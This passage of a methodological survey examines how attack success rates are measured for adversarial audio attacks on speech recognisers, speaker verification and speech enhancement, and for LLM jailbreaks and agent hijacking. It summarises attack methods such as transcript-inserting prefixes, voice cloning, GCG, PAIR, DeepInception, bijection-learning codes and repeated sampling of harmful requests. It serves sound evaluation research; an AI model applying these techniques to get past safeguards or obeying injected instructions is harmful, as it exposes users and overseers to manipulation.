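The fall from 97.6% to 91.5% does not isolate the room's effect on the attack, because the over-the-air tests also used fewer models and more phrases. The error rate in the rest of the transcript fell from about 0.08 with files to 0.022 over the air, probably because the speech was different. The file tests covered a whole test collection, whereas the over-the-air tests used two samples indoors and one in the car, and these may have been easy to recognise.

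### What a word error rate of 1 leaves open

In the untargeted mode, the six Whisper models had average word error rates between 0.997 and 1.034. The two Omnilingual models reached 1.51 and 1.81. These figures show that the transcripts were bad on average, but not in what way. All of the following transcripts of "what time is it" have a word error rate of exactly 1:

| Transcript | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | Words |
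|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| thank you | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| one dime was fit | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| what time is it what time is it | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

These failures have different consequences. A user will probably notice an empty transcript and repeat the question, but fluent but wrong text may end up in the minutes of a meeting. A transcript that repeats a sentence does hardly any harm, since a reader can still see what the speaker said.

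On Whisper tiny, base and small, the averages are within 0.003 of 1. This would happen if nearly every transcript were empty or contained a few unrelated words, because a transcript scores exactly 1 when it shares no words with the speech and is no longer than the speech. But an average of 1 could also come from half the transcripts being perfect and the other half scoring 2.

At least some of the Omnilingual transcripts must have been much longer than the speech, because their average word error rate was about 1.8. Any text can be turned into another by replacing words one for one and then adding or deleting the remainder, so the number of errors never exceeds the number of words in the longer text. A transcript with a word error rate of 1.8 must therefore contain at least 1.8 words for every word spoken. The transcripts may all have been nearly twice as long as the speech, or nine in ten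 may have been empty while the tenth was nine times as long. Either case could produce an average of about 1.8.

Liu and colleagues' search for these prefixes doesn't settle the matter, because it didn't aim at any particular kind of bad transcript. It pushed the encoder's internal representation of the sound as far as possible from that of the clean speech. This raised the word error rate of Whisper large-v3 to 1.03, while a search that only made the correct words less likely raised it to 0.16.

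When an attack aims to make the system transcribe nothing, success is easy to measure directly. Raina and colleagues counted the recordings that produced an empty transcript. They also reported the average number of words per transcript, which shows how close the failed attempts came to an empty one. Reporting this average alongside the word error rate, or listing substitutions, deletions and insertions separately, would show which kind of failure an untargeted attack causes.

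### When a device acts on the transcript

An attack's success rate can be higher or lower when measured by the assistant's action instead of its transcript, and an attacker who wants a door to open cares about the action. If the target phrase is "unlock the front door", an assistant may accept "unlock front door" even though it fails the exact-match test. It may also transcribe the phrase perfectly but refuse to unlock the door until the user gives a PIN. If it mishears the phrase as "on lock the front door", it might even lock the door.

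Liu and colleagues tried two applications that pass Whisper's transcript to a language model. In the first, a user asked a voice assistant for the capital of the United States while a loudspeaker played the prefix for "Give me a wrong answer". The assistant answered Albuquerque, New Mexico. In the second, a prefix inserted "Next week's meeting is cancelled" into a recorded meeting, and a note-taking tool added the cancellation to its summary. These cases show that an inserted phrase can change what an application does. They don't establish a success rate, because Liu and colleagues present one example for each application, and a language model may respond differently if given the same transcript again.

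### Being accepted as somebody else

In speaker recognition, a verification system produces a similarity score rather than a transcript. It compares a voice with the stored voice of the person the speaker claims to be, and accepts the speaker if the score passes a threshold. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) defines an attack as successful when a perturbed recording of one person scores above the threshold for another. The system's operator chooses the threshold, so the success rate of the same recordings can vary widely between operators.

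Raising the threshold lets in fewer strangers but turns away more genuine users. Researchers often set it where these two error rates are equal, and call that shared value the equal error rate. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one attack at this threshold and at a stricter one, taken from a cost formula that NIST uses in its speaker recognition evaluations. The attacker has no recording of the victim but can see the system's similarity scores. The attacker submits 50 voices, uses their scores to estimate the victim's voice, and synthesises speech to match. The attack has no carrier and no perturbation to limit, but its success condition is the same as for a perturbed recording.

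| System | Strangers accepted at the equal-error threshold, no attack | Attack success at that threshold | Attack success at the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDimNet-S | 1.54% | 91.7% | 59.8% |
| ReDimNet-M | 1.31% | 85.5% | 44.3% |
| SimAM-ResNet34 | 1.16% | 76.2% | 34.5% |
| SimAM-ResNet100 | 0.76% | 62.2% | 19.9% |
| TitaNet-L | 0.82% | 68.5% | 17.0% |

The stricter threshold cut the success rate by about a third on the first system and by three quarters on the last, so a paper that reported only one of the two columns would give a quite different impression of the danger. When Hwang and colleagues let the attacker keep adjusting the voice after each score, success reached 100% at both thresholds. The stricter threshold only raised the average number of queries from about 300 to 800, so the protection a threshold gives also depends on how many attempts the system allows.

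The natural baseline for an attack's success rate is the rate at which the system accepts strangers who aren't attacking it. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that the system would accept one stranger in 10,000, then tested it with cloned voices of 50 Mandarin speakers. The system accepted between 43.1% and 82.7% of the clones, depending on the cloning software. Because the baseline was only 0.01%, practically all of these acceptances were due to the cloning.

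In older work, most of an attack's measured success could come from errors the system made without an attack. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Hautamäki and colleagues had professional impersonators imitate the target speakers. The system accepted 11.61% of the attempts, compared with 9.03% without imitation, so imitation added less than three percentage points. By contrast, an early attack with computed perturbations raised the acceptance rate from 4.88% to 94.63%.

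An attack on speaker verification can also aim to make the system reject the genuine user. In *AS2T*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used the same weak, single-step method for both goals, and got strangers accepted 56.9% of the time and genuine users rejected 68.7% of the time. A "success rate against speaker verification" is therefore ambiguous unless the paper states the attack's goal.

### Choosing among enrolled speakers

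An identification system picks one speaker from an enrolled group, so attacks on it can again be targeted or untargeted. Chen and colleagues distinguish closed-set systems, which always name someone from the group, from open-set systems, which reject a voice if its similarity to every enrolled speaker falls below a threshold.

If a stranger speaks to a closed-set system, the system is bound to name an enrolled speaker. An attack that succeeds whenever the stranger passes for any member of the group thus has a success rate of 100% before the attacker does anything. Chen and colleagues left this case out of their tests for that reason. Their results for a system with ten enrolled speakers show how much the other conditions differ. The figures are for strangers' recordings with single-step perturbations, and for the best loss function in each case:

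| The system must take the stranger for | Closed set | Open set |
|---|---|---|
| Any enrolled speaker | 100% without an attack | 95% |
| One enrolled speaker, chosen at random | 82% | 34% |
| The enrolled speaker with the lowest score | 57% | 2% |

The open-set figures range from 2% to 95%, even though all are for the same system and perturbation limit. When the attack used five steps instead of one, every figure rose to at least 99.9%. The choice of success condition therefore matters most when the attack is weak, since an attack that nearly always succeeds has about the same success rate for easy and hard goals.

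For recordings of enrolled speakers, Chen and colleagues calculated untargeted success on closed-set systems as 100% minus the system's accuracy under attack. This formula also counts mistakes the system would make without an attack. One of their 14 recognisers identified only 58.8% of clean recordings correctly, so an attack that changed nothing would score 41.2% on it. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) mostly uses the same formula, but on a verification system with 99.66% accuracy on clean speech. Such mistakes can add no more than 0.34 percentage points there, so the attack caused almost all of the reported 100% success.

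Lan and colleagues list the equal error rate as an indirect measure of an attack's success, since researchers can compare the rate before and after the attack. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) reports that an attack with 200 search steps raised one system's equal error rate from 1.25% to 81.20%. A rate above 50% means that the system tends to score false identity claims higher than genuine ones.

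Researchers measure the equal error rate under attack at a new threshold, where the two kinds of error balance. A system in use keeps its old threshold, so this rate isn't an attack success rate. If the attacker alters only strangers' recordings, the new threshold is far above the old one, since the system rejects 81.20% of genuine users at the new threshold and only 1.25% at the old one. At the old, lower threshold, the system would then accept at least 81.20% of the strangers, and probably more.

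### When the output is sound

Speech enhancement systems take a noisy recording and output cleaner speech, for instance in a hearing aid or on a phone call. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, perturbed noisy recordings so that the system output a different sentence. The output may resemble the attacker's sentence closely, vaguely or not at all, and the task doesn't define how close the match must be for the attack to count as a success.

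Makarov and colleagues therefore report degrees of success. They drew 100 random pairs of a noisy recording and a clean target sentence of similar length, and compared the system's output with the target sentence. They calculated the word error rate by transcribing the output with five versions of Whisper and averaging the results. A second measure, ESTOI, estimates how intelligible the output is by comparing it with the target recording, with 1 as the best score. A third, DistillMOS, predicts how listeners would rate the sound quality from 1 to 5.

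The tests covered three kinds of system. One computes the clean speech directly, and another computes a mask and applies it to the noisy sound. The third is a diffusion model, which starts from a very noisy version and removes the noise in many small, partly random steps.

| System | Perturbation | Word error rate | Intelligibility | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Unlimited | 0.02 | 0.94 | 4.16 |
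| Direct | Limited | 0.20 | 0.68 | 2.54 |
| Mask | Limited | 0.23 | 0.64 | 2.19 |
| Diffusion | Unlimited | 0.47 | 0.69 | 3.40 |
| Diffusion | Limited | 0.80 | 0.24 | 2.12 |

"Limited" means that the perturbation's energy was capped and that the perturbation had to stay within 20 dB of the masking threshold. Without those limits, the attack on the direct system was nearly perfect, but the perturbation was louder than the recording that was supposed to mask it.

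The measures don't always agree. With limited perturbations, the mask system and the diffusion model have almost the same predicted quality, 2.19 and 2.12, but the mask system outputs most of the attacker's words and the diffusion model outputs few of them. DistillMOS rates the output without comparing it to the target sentence, so its score doesn't show whether the attacker's words came through. The word error rate does measure this, but it uses Whisper's transcript in place of what a person wearing the hearing aid would hear. Whisper may use context to recover words that a listener would miss, or get words wrong because of distortions that a listener would ignore.

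A few extreme cases also skew the averages. For the limited attack on the direct system, the mean word error rate is 0.20, with a standard deviation of 1.02, about five times the mean. Since the rate can't fall below zero, a small number of very high values must be responsible. For example, 99 pairs at 0.1 and one at 10 would give nearly the same mean and standard deviation. The attack would then have put about nine in ten of the attacker's words into almost every output, a better result for the attacker than the average suggests. The share of pairs below a stated word error rate would show this directly, but the researchers would have to choose the cut-off.

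## Success as a fraction of inputs, attempts or goals

After deciding what counts as a success, researchers still have to choose what to divide the number of successes by. Suppose a system gives the right output for 80 of 100 inputs, but for only 20 of them after an attacker alters them. A paper could report any of three figures as the attack success rate. The system's error rate under attack is 80%. Its accuracy has dropped by 60 percentage points. If the attack corrected none of the system's original mistakes, it changed 60 of the 80 correct outputs to wrong ones, or 75%.

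The error under attack tells a user how often the output is wrong during an attack, whatever the reason. The drop in accuracy shows how much of that error the attack added. The share of flipped outputs estimates how likely the attack is to spoil an input that the system would otherwise handle. A second system with lower accuracy shows how far the three can diverge:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
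| Correct without an attack | 80% | 40% |
| Correct under attack | 20% | 10% |
| Error under attack | 80% | 90% |
| Drop in accuracy | 60 points | 30 points |
| Initially correct outputs flipped | 75% | 75% |

System B looks less robust when judged by its error under attack but more robust when judged by its drop in accuracy, only because it was less accurate before the attack. The last row is the fairest comparison for judging how well the attack works.

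Calculating that row properly requires a record of each input. If the attack corrected 5 of System A's 20 original mistakes, only 15 of the 80 originally correct outputs stayed correct, so the attack made the other 65 wrong, or 81% of the 80. Accuracy would still be 80% before the attack and 20% after it. Researchers can avoid the problem by attacking only inputs that the system gets right, which makes all three figures the same. The result then applies only to those inputs, which may be easier than average.

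### Baseline rates

The recogniser that Qin and colleagues attacked transcribed only 58.6% of 1,000 clean sentences perfectly. If any error counts as an untargeted success, an attack that left the audio unchanged would have scored 41.4%. The recogniser's word error rate was only 4.47%, but a single wrong word makes the whole sentence count as an error.

If an attack on this recogniser had an untargeted success rate of 90%, it would have added 48.6 percentage points to the baseline rate. Assuming it corrected no mistakes, it would have caused errors in 83% of the sentences that were previously transcribed correctly. For a targeted attack with a long target phrase, the baseline rate is practically zero, so subtracting it makes almost no difference.

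Attacks on language models have baseline rates too. A jailbreak is a way of getting a language model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse, and the baseline rate is the share of requests that succeed without one. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreaks with 50 harmful requests on three open models. On Vicuna, an older model, 24% of the unchanged requests (12 of 50) succeeded according to one of their judges. With GCG, a jailbreak that appends a computed string of characters to the request, 34% (17 of 50) succeeded. As many as 12 of those 17 could have been requests that needed no attack.

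A high baseline rate may also mean that the requests were harmless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, which reported baseline rates of 31% to 52% depending on the model. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A helpful answer would not break the companies' rules under any reasonable reading, yet the earlier study would have counted it as a successful attack.

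### Many attempts at one goal

A goal is one outcome the attacker wants, such as an answer to a particular harmful request, and an attempt is one try at it. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that in jailbreaking, the attack success rate is usually a fraction of goals, despite its name. If one success in several attempts is enough for a goal to count as achieved, allowing more attempts raises the rate without making the attack any better.

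Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, K attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time, and at least one of 392 about 98% of the time.

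This formula holds for one goal, and it can be badly wrong for a collection of goals that differ in difficulty. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for such differences by assuming that p varies between goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and its average is α/(α + β). The expected share of goals that succeed within K attempts is then 1 − B(α, β + K)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. All the rows below have the same success rate on a single attempt:

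| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 90 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 60% | 98% |
| Varies moderately (α = 1, β = 99) | 1% | 48% | 80% |
| Near zero for most goals, higher for a few (α = 0.1, β = 9.9) | 1% | 21% | 31% |

A single-attempt success rate doesn't determine the rate for many attempts, and an estimate that assumes every goal has the average success rate will generally be too high. A Beta distribution may not fit the variation between goals either. In the experiments of *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some goals succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail succeeded rarely. A single Beta curve couldn't reproduce even the results already measured, so the study drew no conclusions beyond its 100 attempts per goal. Finding the rate at 1,000 attempts may require making 1,000 attempts per goal.

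Some attackers need more than one success in many attempts, so *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a stricter measure that counts a goal only if all k attempts succeed. An attack that works 90% of the time on every goal would score almost 100% on "at least one of ten" and 35% on "all ten". Protopopov's best recording produced the target phrase in four of ten playbacks, so its success rate for that single goal is 100% if one success is enough, 40% if each playback counts separately, and 0% if every playback must work.

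Many attacks use early stopping, which ends the attempts on a goal after the first success. This saves effort and doesn't change the fraction of goals met, but it makes the fraction of successful attempts depend heavily on the hard goals. If nine goals succeed on the first attempt and the tenth fails 91 times, the attacker has met 90% of the goals, but only 9% of the attempts have succeeded. The attack also needs a judge to decide when to stop. If that judge wrongly reports a success, the search ends before any later attempt that would have satisfied the final judge.

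A simple remedy is to record the number of the first successful attempt for each goal. A goal first achieved on the seventh attempt counts as a success for every budget of seven or more attempts, so one experiment yields the success rate for all smaller budgets. This works as long as the attack would have made the same first attempts under a smaller budget.

### Best of 392 against a single response

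Chouldechova and colleagues found that a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues compared two attacks using very different numbers of responses per request. The study reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for its own method, generation exploitation, and 31% for GCG, and concluded that its method was more effective. Generation exploitation sends a harmful request to the model repeatedly while varying the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues took eight responses with each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. They used a scoring model to select the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it was a success. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of optimisation and then took one response.

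The 89% is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% is the share for which a single response succeeds. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would nearly always count as a success by the first measure and as a failure by the second. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a better comparison would also give GCG 392 chances, using the intermediate strings it produced. They didn't run this comparison, so the published figures don't establish whether generation exploitation is the better method.

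They tested whether the settings mattered by taking 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single response stayed at around 20% under nearly all settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is.

These two results are compatible because the same average success rate per attempt can come from different distributions across requests. If one request in five always succeeds and the rest never do, making 49 attempts at each request still succeeds on only 20% of them. If every request has a one in five chance on each attempt, 49 attempts succeed on more than 99.99%. Higher temperatures moved the model partway from the first case towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but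 more requests had at least a small chance of success.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tried repetition without a jailbreak. They sent the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' study, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat and took 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier study, the best of the 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But a 60% success rate in 50 attempts is weak evidence that a jailbreak's prompts help, since repeating the unmodified requests produced a higher rate.

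A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, but Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that the same thing can happen at ordinary settings. They sent each of 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. None of the requests had succeeded with a single response, but half succeeded at least once in 100 responses, according to the same judge. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. Such checks are essential because a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed responses would report a success for about 40% of goals after 50 attempts per goal, even if every response had failed.

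### Attackers who try again

Real attackers do retry, and asking a chatbot the same thing fifty times takes almost no effort, so a success rate for many attempts may describe the danger better than a rate for one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes this case in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), using a test of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. The attacks hid instructions in data the agent read. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate against an agent running on a 2024 model was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every case had a 57% chance on each attempt, practically all would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some cases were much harder than the average suggests.

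If retrying is easy, researchers have good reason to report success rates over many attempts, but not to give one attack 392 attempts and its rival one. Retrying is just as easy for the rival, and for someone who keeps sending the plain request. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend a matched baseline: if an attack may collect five answers per request, researchers should test the unchanged request with five attempts as well as with one. The difference in success between the attack and the five plain requests is then due to the attack's changes to the prompt.

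The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker's situation. A person at a keyboard can read each refusal and try again. Someone playing a perturbed recording near a voice assistant risks discovery with every playback, and a caller who never sees the transcript can't tell whether another attempt is necessary. CAISI analysed a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, or about 19,000 attempts per model if spread evenly. With that many attempts, an attack with a one in 10,000 chance of working each time would have about an 85% chance of succeeding at least once against a given model. At least one success in a competition of that size is therefore weak evidence about how easy a model is to attack.

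Nguyen and colleagues also showed that changing the budgets can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, they compared DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, with another jailbreak that rewrites the request over several rounds. They used the same 50 requests and judge for both.

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original budget | One response | Five separate searches of up to five rounds |
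| Original success rate | 32% | 64% |
| Revised budget | Five responses | One search of up to five rounds |
| Revised success rate | 66% | 16% |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. The response limit alone may not explain this, because rewriting also lost four of its five starting points, and each round builds on the one before. The revised budgets are equal only in the number of candidate responses, because rewriting also calls the model to rephrase the request and check for refusals.

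If DeepInception had had a 32% chance of success on every request, at least one of five independent responses would have succeeded for 85% of requests. The actual figure was 66%, which is further evidence that requests differ in difficulty. Rewriting succeeded on 16% of requests, below the 24% for unchanged requests to Vicuna with one response each. That gap is only four requests out of 50 and could be chance, since the whole experiment was not repeated, but there is no sign that a single search of this kind helped.

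### Many settings of one attack

An attack usually has settings of its own, such as the template for its prompts or the number of examples it shows the model. Papers often report the best setting. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose adding two measures:

variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

union coverage = share of goals met under at least one setting

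Variant sensitivity is 0 if all settings work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. It therefore shows how typical the best success rate is. Union coverage measures how many goals an attacker can achieve by trying every setting.

Maple and colleagues tested PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly revises a prompt to get past another model's safeguards. They combined three templates with one, two or three rounds of revision and tried each of the nine settings on 100 harmful requests. Against Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 69% of requests and the mean across settings was 39.7%. The mean was therefore 42.5% lower than the best, a variant sensitivity of 0.425. At least one setting succeeded on 88% of requests (the union coverage), which is higher than the best single setting because the templates worked on partly different requests.

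An attacker can use several settings in turn, so the best setting's success rate is not all that matters, even if a sensible attacker would choose that setting. A defender who prepared only for it would overlook 19 of the 100 requests. But union coverage counts a request as a success if any setting works, so it is a rate for repeated attempts. Some of those 19 requests might have succeeded if the attacker had simply run the best setting three times. Running the best setting as many times as there are settings would show how much the variety contributes.

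Variant sensitivity depends on which settings the researchers include. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the model a code that replaces some letters of the alphabet and then sends the request in that code. Maple and colleagues tried 36 settings on Mistral-7B. The best had a success rate of 81%, the mean was 15.9%, and variant sensitivity was 0.80. But the six most successful settings left all 26 letters unchanged, so they used no code. Among those six, the mean was 65.7% and variant sensitivity was only 0.19. No setting that changed any letters got above 28%. The summary figures alone would suggest that the code is very effective in some settings and much less so in others. Publishing the rate for each setting, as Maple and colleagues also recommend, shows that the highest rates came from settings without a code.

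Picking the best of many settings also favours lucky results. If 49 settings all had a true success rate of 20% and researchers tried each on 100 different requests, the best would score about 29% by chance. Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the setting on one group of requests and measuring its success on another.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that one study used the label "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one variant met, while another used it for the success rate of the single best variant. If two variants each succeed on a different half of the goals, "Top-1" is 100% in the first sense and 50% in the second.

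### How precise a rate is

An attack that succeeds on 92 of 100 recordings might have succeeded on 88 or 95 of another hundred. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval suits proportions, and for n cases with an observed success rate p̂ it is:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 92 of 100 it runs from about 85% to 96%. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, chose it for their tests of jailbreak defences because several of their rates were close to 0 or 1. The more familiar interval, p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails there. For 100 successes out of 100 it has no width, as if no failure were possible, while the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations with 100 cases that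 the familiar 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small samples.

All of this assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 100 recordings are two spoken sentences, each played 50 times, and the researchers want to know how well the attack would work on other sentences. If one sentence is easy to attack, the attack is more likely to succeed on all 50 of its recordings. The recordings are clustered, so they provide less information than 100 different sentences would. Liu and colleagues' indoor tests had a similar structure, with 100 recordings per model from two samples of speech.

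Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that allows for clusters by adding up how far results within each cluster deviate from the average together. If all clusters have m cases and any two cases in a cluster have correlation ρ, the clusters shrink the sample to an effective size of:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is 100 and m is 50. Nobody has measured ρ for this made-up example, so the correlations below are assumptions:

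| Assumed correlation | Effective number of recordings | 95% Wilson interval for 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 85% to 96% |
| 0.02 | 51 | 81% to 97% |
| 0.1 | 17 | 70% to 98% |
| 1 | 2 | 29% to nearly 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the interval more than twice as wide. Two sentences are also too few to estimate the correlation. If the attack succeeded on 46 playbacks of each sentence, Miller's formula would give a standard error of practically zero. If it succeeded on 50 playbacks of one and 42 of the other, the formula would give about twice the ordinary standard error. Bowyer and colleagues found more generally that even intervals corrected for clusters are too narrow when there is little data. Fixing this requires recording more sentences.

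On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Repeated answers to the same request are clusters too, and *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, warns against treating them as separate cases. Taking more answers per request reduces the noise in each request's success rate, but with diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, four answers per question halve the variance of the overall score, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

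Comparing two attacks on the same goals can be more precise if researchers keep the result for each goal. Suppose one attack meets 60 of 100 goals and another meets 50. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 10-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way, so it could be due to chance. If the first attack met every goal that the second did, plus ten more, the margin shrinks to about 6 points, and the first attack is very probably better. If instead the first attack met 30 goals that the second missed, and the second met 20 that the first missed, the success rates are the same but the margin stays at about 14 points.

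## How loud, how noticeable and how costly an attack is

Attacks with nearly the same success rate can differ greatly in what they do to the sound and how much work they take. In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) ran four attacks on Whisper tiny, the smallest version of Whisper, using 100 synthesised sentences, and counted any change in the transcript as a success. Their own attack, GATAS, alters individual speech sounds inside the speech synthesiser. The waveform attack mixes random noise into the finished recording. SMACK (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) changes the rhythm and melody of the speech. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a white-box search that takes small gradient steps and scales the perturbation back whenever it exceeds its limit.

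| Attack | Success rate | Listeners' rating of the sound (1 to 5) | Queries per recording | Seconds per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATAS | 98% | 4.81 | 5,067 | 222 |
| PGD | 100% | 3.73 | 200 | 16 |
| SMACK | 100% | 1.31 | 300 | 224 |
| Waveform | 99% | 1.24 | 7,039 | 362 |

GATAS has the lowest success rate, but its recordings sounded almost as clean as the unaltered ones, which listeners rated 4.92. Listeners rated the waveform attack's recordings near 1, which means the sound was heavily corrupted. A recogniser can be expected to make mistakes on such recordings, so the waveform attack's 99% is much weaker evidence of a flaw in Whisper than GATAS's 98%. To interpret a success rate, a reader also needs to know how large and how noticeable the perturbation was, and how many queries or hours the attack took.

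### Peak and energy

A common limit on a perturbation is the maximum-change norm, which is the largest change to any single sample:

‖δ‖∞ = max over i of |δᵢ|

Carlini and Wagner's decibel measure compares this peak with the carrier's peak. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) instead compares the energy of the whole carrier with that of the whole perturbation, where energy is the sum of the squared samples:

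SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂), where ‖x‖₂ = √(x₁² + x₂² + …)

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. Decibels convert to amplitude as they do for peaks, so at 20 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the carrier's amplitude and a hundredth of its energy.

Two perturbations can rank in opposite orders by peak and by energy. Suppose one second of speech has 16,000 samples with a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1, and so an energy of 160. A steady hiss changes every sample by 0.01, while a click changes only 16 samples, each by 0.1. The click's peak is ten times as high as the hiss's, but its energy is 0.16, compared with 1.6 for the hiss.

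| Perturbation | Largest change | Energy | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiss | 0.01 | 1.6 | 20 dB |
| Click | 0.1 | 0.16 | 30 dB |

The click has ten times the peak of the hiss but a tenth of its energy. A limit of 0.05 on the change to any sample would allow the hiss and forbid the click, while a minimum SNR of 25 dB would do the reverse. Neither rule shows which sound a listener would find more noticeable.

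SNR also depends on how much of the recording the noise covers. If the hiss lasted only a tenth of a second, its SNR over the full second would be 30 dB, even though it would be just as loud while it lasted. Segmental SNR reduces this problem by averaging the ratios for short stretches of the recording. Among the sample recordings for *Precision Varying Prediction*, perturbations with segmental SNRs of 24.5 dB and 8.9 dB both produced the exact target phrase. Both count equally as successes, although the second perturbation is about six times as large in amplitude relative to the original audio.

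Researchers can make success rates comparable by fixing the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) sets it at 20 dB in every test and checks the finished recordings, which had a median of 20.03 dB. This rules out loudness as an explanation for differences between the tests, but the results cover only one loudness level.

### Success as a curve

A curve showing the success rate at each budget gives a fuller result. One experiment is enough to draw it if the attack searches for the quietest perturbation that works on each recording. Suppose the quietest successful perturbations for five recordings had SNRs of 35, 31, 28, 22 and 15 dB. The success rate is then 40% if the SNR must be at least 30 dB, 80% if it must be at least 20 dB, and 100% if it must be at least 10 dB.

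Other attacks need a separate run for each limit. Makarov and colleagues did this with their attack on speech enhancement, in which the attacker wants the system to output a different sentence. These are their results for the system that computes clean speech directly, with the same masking rule throughout:

| Mean SNR | Perturbation's share of the amplitude | Word error rate against the attacker's sentence |
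|---|---|---|
| 32.5 dB | 2% | 1.17 |
| 21.2 dB | 9% | 0.45 |
| 12.9 dB | 23% | 0.20 |
| 5.6 dB | 52% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 dB | 94% | 0.19 |

The same attack failed almost completely at 32.5 dB and got most of the attacker's words into the transcript at 12.9 dB. Making the perturbation even louder gained practically nothing. Raising the loudness limit can't make the best possible attack worse, because every quieter perturbation is still allowed, so the small rise from 0.17 to 0.19 must come from chance or an imperfect search.

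Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* gives similar figures for Deep Speech 2, an older CTC recogniser. Armory is a test bed for defences against adversarial attacks, and the US defence research agency DARPA funded it. The software version behind the figures came out around mid-2021, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*. Kenansville, one of the attacks in the table, removes some of the speech's frequency components without any search.

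| Attack | No attack | 40 dB | 30 dB | 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenansville, untargeted | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| PGD, untargeted | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| PGD, targeted | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

All of these figures, including those for the targeted attack, are word error rates against the words actually spoken. The bottom row therefore shows how badly the targeted attack damaged the transcript, but not how often the target phrase appeared.

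The untargeted error falls as the permitted noise shrinks, and at 40 dB Kenansville has no effect. But the untargeted PGD figures are suspiciously low. At 20 dB the targeted search produced more than twice as much error, using perturbations that were also available to the untargeted search, so 0.46 can't be the highest error possible at 20 dB. A curve of error against permitted noise shows the results of one search, and a better search can raise it.

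Armory also ran Qin and colleagues' masking attack with different numbers of steps in the first stage of the search. The word error rate was 0.63 with 100 steps, 0.20 with 200 and 0.11 with 400. Armory's table doesn't give the reference text for these rows, but it is almost certainly the target phrase, because otherwise more searching would have made the attack steadily worse. An error rate of 0.11 therefore means that the attacker got nearly every word of the target phrase. The same column also lists 0.11 for Kenansville at 30 dB, where it means that the attack did almost nothing.

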